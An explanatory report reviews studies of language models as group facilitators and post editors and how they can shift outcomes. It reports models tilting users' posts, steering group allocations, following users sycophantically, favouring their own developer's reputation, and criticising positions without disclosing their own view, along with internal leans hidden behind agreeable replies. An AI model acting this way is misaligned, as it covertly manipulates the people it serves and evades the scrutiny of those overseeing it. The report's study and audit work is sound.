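### Dividing $7,200 among charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had groups of three split a real donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. Its two experiments, run in November 2025, had 879 participants (846 different people, some of whom took part twice).

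Each group played three rounds. In each round, members privately divided a budget among three charities, chatted with each other for five minutes, then privately divided it again. Groups whose final splits agreed more closely had more influence on the real payout, so members had a reason to seek agreement.

The first experiment, with 204 participants, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, which are mediators that guide a live discussion. All three received the same short prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. The second experiment, with 675 participants, used only Gemini and compared two sets of instructions against having no facilitator. One set told the model to summarise, and the other told it to watch for problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and respond briefly. Both sets described the model as neutral and told it not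 to introduce ideas.

| Second experiment, averages per round | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (0 to 100) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Words written by the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the model | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Unevenness of participation | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
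| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement. There was little room for improvement because more than half of the groups without a facilitator already reached the maximum score.

The allocations nevertheless differed, which a council that checked only whether its groups agreed would have missed. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the round's budget with the problem-spotting facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. With three charities in a round, the average share is 33%, so the larger drop is about a sixth of that.

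Parisi and colleagues label this analysis exploratory because they chose the number of groups to detect changes in agreement, not shifts for single charities. With nine charities and two facilitators there were 18 comparisons, and on average about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The shifts for the women's fund passed a much stricter test (p < 0.001), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the analysis compared the groups' final splits, not how far each group had moved from its initial ones. If the groups without a facilitator liked the fund more from the start, part of the gap existed before the model wrote anything. The members of a group also influence one another, so a test that treated them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

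The evidence from the first experiment is weaker. Groups with Gemini gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than groups without a facilitator did, but the groups without a facilitator were made up of people from outside that experiment.

### Repeating the proposal that stands out

Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the facilitators often restated the splits that members proposed, including unusual ones. Repetition can make an extreme number look like a serious option, and later proposals may then stay close to it.

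One group in the first experiment had to divide money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member started with a 40/40/20 split, and another started with 50/50/0 but offered to change it. Gemini repeated both splits and asked whether the group was firm about funding only animals. It then proposed 50/50/0 and asked the members to confirm it. It also invited arguments for funding the orphans, but nobody offered any. All three members agreed to 50/50/0 within 90 seconds of its first mention. They all preferred the animal charities, so they might have reached a similar split without Gemini's help.

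Repeating extreme proposals can shift a charity's average allocation in one direction even if the model has no preference. Suppose most people want to give a charity about 30%, a few want to give it nothing, and nobody wants to give it 60%. The extreme proposals are then all low, so repeating them lowers the average. Consistent with this, facilitators tended to cause larger shifts for charities whose allocations varied widely among groups without a facilitator.

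The shift for the women's fund fits less well, because it was larger with the problem-spotting facilitator than with the one that mainly summarised. The model may also have repeated some extreme proposals and not others, which would be a bias of its own. To separate these explanations, researchers could count how often members made high and low proposals and how often the model repeated each kind.

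### Feeling included and being included

Participants clearly preferred the facilitated rounds, and many who preferred them wrote that the model made sure everyone was heard. Inclusion was the most common reason across the two facilitators in the second experiment, with 196 mentions. But participation, measured by how much the number of messages varied within a group, was about as uneven as before. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

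The survey results suggest that fewer people had this illusion than the phrase implies. Across all participants, the average rating for feeling heard was no higher with a facilitator. The praise came from people explaining why they had liked having a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the facilitated process more, but they did not ask about trust in their questionnaires, and average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions.

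Message counts are also a crude measure of inclusion, because one message that changes the group's mind matters more than five that nobody answers. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) tested a language model as a facilitator in a task where each person had some facts that the others lacked, and the group needed to combine them to identify the best option. Groups with the facilitator shared more facts in the same time but were no more likely to choose that option. A facilitator can therefore help people contribute without giving their contributions more influence on the result.

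In the first experiment by Parisi and colleagues, too, how much participants liked a model was a poor guide to how much they participated. Groups wrote the most messages with Claude Haiku 4.5, which participants liked least and which wrote the least of the three models. Gemini wrote 539 words per round, more than four times as many as the three group members combined.

### Neutral instructions and tilted posts

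Evidence that a model can have its own lean is stronger for written posts than for live groups. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's social media posts or turn their arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. They used the system prompt to instruct the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. The study first appeared in May 2026, and a November revision added newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

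The researchers measured bias in three steps:

1. For each topic, they used five text encoders to find the average position of human texts in favour and of human texts against.
2. They scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), depending on which average it was closer to.
3. They subtracted the original text's score from the rewritten text's score.

They used equal numbers of texts from each side, so a model that only made every text more forceful would push the two sides in opposite directions, and the changes would roughly cancel.

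When Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it shifted them on balance toward "in favour" on five of six topics and against atheism on the sixth. Most other models showed similar patterns. The lean is clearest in rewrites that switched sides, which the main analysis left out on the grounds that users would be unlikely to publish them.

| Share of texts that switched sides | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
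|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

The newer model switched sides less often, but mostly in the same directions.

Political opinion is only one possible cause of these shifts. Gemma's milder shifts favoured both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which looks more like a tendency to make posts friendlier. Models also missed sarcasm. One post mocked alarm about melting ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B turned it into a sincere call for climate action. The scoring method also adds some error, because it correctly classified only 82% of the human posts about feminism.

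A model's stated opinion correlated only moderately (0.41) with its bias. The models expressed positive views of atheism when asked but tended to shift posts against it. A council therefore can't reliably tell how a model will edit residents' opinions by asking what the model thinks.

### A lean written into the system prompt

Tsirtsis and colleagues also added a sentence about the model's views to the start of Gemma's system prompt, while keeping the instruction to preserve the user's meaning. They tested six such sentences, three conservative and three liberal, each stating the view more or less strongly, and treated the neutral prompt as the midpoint.

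As the prefix became more liberal, the model's edits became more favourable to Clinton and less favourable to Trump. The bias in favour of abortion weakened, and could reverse, as the prefix became more conservative. The researchers ran this test on one model, mainly to check that their measure worked, but it shows that one sentence from an operator can tilt the edits a model makes for people who never see that sentence. System prompts also changed how much models gave away in dictator games and how equally they divided work.

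An operator's instruction can have this effect without naming a topic or a side. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses xAI's Grok to add context to posts. They took 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, ran X's published prompt on each post five times, and had GPT-5.4 classify the 1,170 resulting claims. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims backed the post and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion rights, most claims backed the post and 4% opposed it.

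They then removed each of the prompt's four guidelines in turn. One was to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. With all four guidelines, Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to back a post against abortion than one in favour. Removing the "truthful and based" guideline cut that gap by about 20 points, and the remaining bias was not statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended or even noticed the effect. The posts date from 2016 and cover one topic, so the result may not hold for newer posts or other subjects.

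### How small shifts add up

One edited post changes little, but people also read other people's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula for how opinions spread. Each person's next opinion is a mix of their original opinion and what they read from others:

next opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of others' posts

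A larger λ means a more stubborn person. The AI edits each post before others read it, moving it partway toward a fixed position ν. The edited post is m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν, so a smaller m means heavier editing.

Suppose opinions average 0.5, the AI pulls toward 0.8, and *m* is 0.9. The first round of editing moves the average post by 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. Readers shift slightly toward what they read and write their next posts from there, and the AI then edits those posts too. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the average opinion finally moves by

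(1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)) × the first shift

With λ = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or 1.9, and the average settles at about 0.56. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7 and the average settles at 0.64. If people are very stubborn, the multiplier can fall below 1.

The researchers also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users, using editing patterns measured from Gemma. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the first one. That is the maximum over many settings, and the ratio can be large just because the first shift was tiny. The simulations also assume that these users accept every edit. No people took part, so the results show how a bias could grow but are not evidence that it has grown on any platform. A bias would have little time to grow this way in a single meeting, but it would have many more rounds if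 a city used the same model for a year of online consultation.

### Agreement among models

A lean can also grow when models discuss a question among themselves, as they might if each resident sent an AI representative. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a formula that physicists use for magnets. Each model chooses between two options, and *m* now stands for the average choice, from −1 (all choose the first) to 1 (all choose the second). In simplified form:

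next m = tanh((J × m + h) / T)

*h* is each model's own lean, *J* is how strongly it conforms to the others, and *T* is the temperature, or randomness. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

With a very small lean (h = 0.05) and T = 1, 52.5% of the models choose the favoured option in the first round, before they see each other's answers. The table shows what happens in later rounds.

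| Share choosing the favoured option | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong conformity (J = 2) | 52.5% | 57% | 67% | 81% | 93% | 98% |
| Weak conformity (J = 0.5) | 52.5% | 54% | 54% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The models have the same lean in both rows. The runaway effect starts when *J* exceeds *T*. In real debates, which usually involve three to ten models, the change is more gradual.

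Okawa found this pattern in debates about investments and about the quality of chatbot answers. At a temperature of 0.1, a lean in the first answers became a shared position within one or two rounds. For example, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano agreed on portfolios with too many US stocks. Higher temperatures weakened the effect. However, Okawa's conformity estimates for the GPT models were negative in a test about gender stereotypes. Under the formula, such models should resist a biased consensus, but GPT-4.1 Nano reached one on the same kind of task, so the formula describes some models better than others.

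Okawa also tested whether mixing models reduces bias, using groups of three drawn from GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. The task had no right answer, and the experimenters added leans of different strengths. Mixing reduced the bias but did not remove it. Mixed groups ended with average choices between −0.5 and 0.2, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 for groups of identical models.

It may help even less with political questions, because different models often lean the same way. Tsirtsis and colleagues found broadly similar biases across model families. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) used ratings from 7,434 people and found that GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama all leaned liberal by default, while Grok did not. A council of those first four would therefore add little variety on political topics.

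### Drift toward whoever the model answers to

A model may also drift toward a view that a user or operator merely states. This can produce the same reply as the model's own lean, so a good test has to separate the two. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) does so by comparing the model's verdicts with a neutral user, one who agrees and one who disagrees. If the verdict stays the same for all three, that suggests it is the model's own opinion, and if it changes with the user, that suggests sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

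Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured both influences in one-to-one advice. They first made six models choose a side on 220 contested questions. In new conversations, a user then leaned toward one side or the other and asked for help. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the advising model had chosen. If *a* is the score when the user leans toward that side, and *b* the score when the user leans away from it, then

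model's influence = (a + b) / 2

user's influence = (a − b) / 2

A model that gives scores of 3 and −1 has an influence of 1, and its user has an influence of 2. A model that only follows its user gives scores of 4 and −4, so its own influence is 0.

On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen 3.8 27B and Ministral 14B mostly sided with the user, while Grok 4.6 leaned toward its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of replies, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%. All six could argue either side equally well when asked, so these differences don't come from a lack of ability.

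When users asked about a hypothetical case, a model criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies if it had chosen the other side, and in 16% if it had chosen the same side. The models did not disclose their own view in 85% of the critical replies. Claude disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies and Grok in 1%.

When users disagree, a mediator that tends to side with its users might favour whoever wrote first or at greatest length, or the person who set up the discussion. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a useful test for this. It uses 60 disputes written for the study, each with the same facts told from both parties' points of view, and measures whether a model supports a position more when the prompt calls it "my" opinion than when it calls it "their" opinion. A council could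 run the same check with "the council's" opinion.

Models can also favour their developer, which is often a different company from the operator. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own company's controversies more favourably than other companies' models did. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The researchers didn't prompt the models to show this favouritism, and its cause is unknown. It would matter if, for example, a city used one of these models to mediate a debate about buying AI systems.

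Models can favour a view with or without an instruction to do so, but the evidence for the two cases comes from different settings. Without an instruction, models tilted people's posts and pushed users toward the models' own side, and some followed whatever view the user stated. When the system prompt included a political sentence, Gemma's edits moved toward the view it expressed. The charity groups are the closest test of a live mediator, and they show a possible shift without any instruction to favour a charity. None of these experiments told a group's mediator what its operator thought and then measured whether the group moved that way. The political sentences given to Gemma come close, but they assigned a view to the model itself, which is a stronger push than mentioning the operator's view.

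### Disclosure and audits

Telling people that an AI is present doesn't tell them which way it leans. Participants in the charity experiments knew when a model had joined the chat. So did the 894 people in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), who discussed political proposals with an AI facilitator told to stay neutral. Their opinions still moved toward the proposals by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, though discussion alone may explain this small change. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), however, found that models in one-to-one voice conversations shifted people's opinions compared with a control group, even without instructions to persuade.

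European law also mostly concerns whether AI was used. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a council that had an official check each group statement might not have to disclose anything. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that neither this law nor the EU's Digital Services Act clearly requires companies to test for or prevent subtle political tilts in edited text.

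Publishing the system prompt is more useful, because outsiders can remove one instruction at a time, as the researchers did with Grok. The facilitator in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* goes further by following a written rulebook and citing the rules behind each decision. An auditor can check whether a rule favours one side, though the model could still apply a fair rule unevenly.

If a model's internal activity can be inspected, an audit can also look for a lean that doesn't show in its replies. Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple program to read Ministral's own side on policy questions from its internal activity. The program was right 88% of the time, compared with a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies almost always followed the user. To test whether such a lean can affect the output, the researchers also pushed the models' internal activity in the opposite direction, which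 reversed the advice in two of the three open models. An operator that rents a closed model can't run these checks.

Any operator can compare results, but it needs many of them to detect a shift. Finke and Casper found the shift away from the women's fund only through statistics over thousands of replies, and no single charity discussion would have revealed it. A council could run some groups with the model and some without, record every member's opinion before and after, and compare how support for each option changed. It could also check the mediator's drafts against Stray's definition of neutrality, under which an answer should win as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides, with similar approval from each. If supporters of the cycle paths rate the drafts far higher than opponents do, the council has a reason to rerun the same opinions with a different prompt or model.
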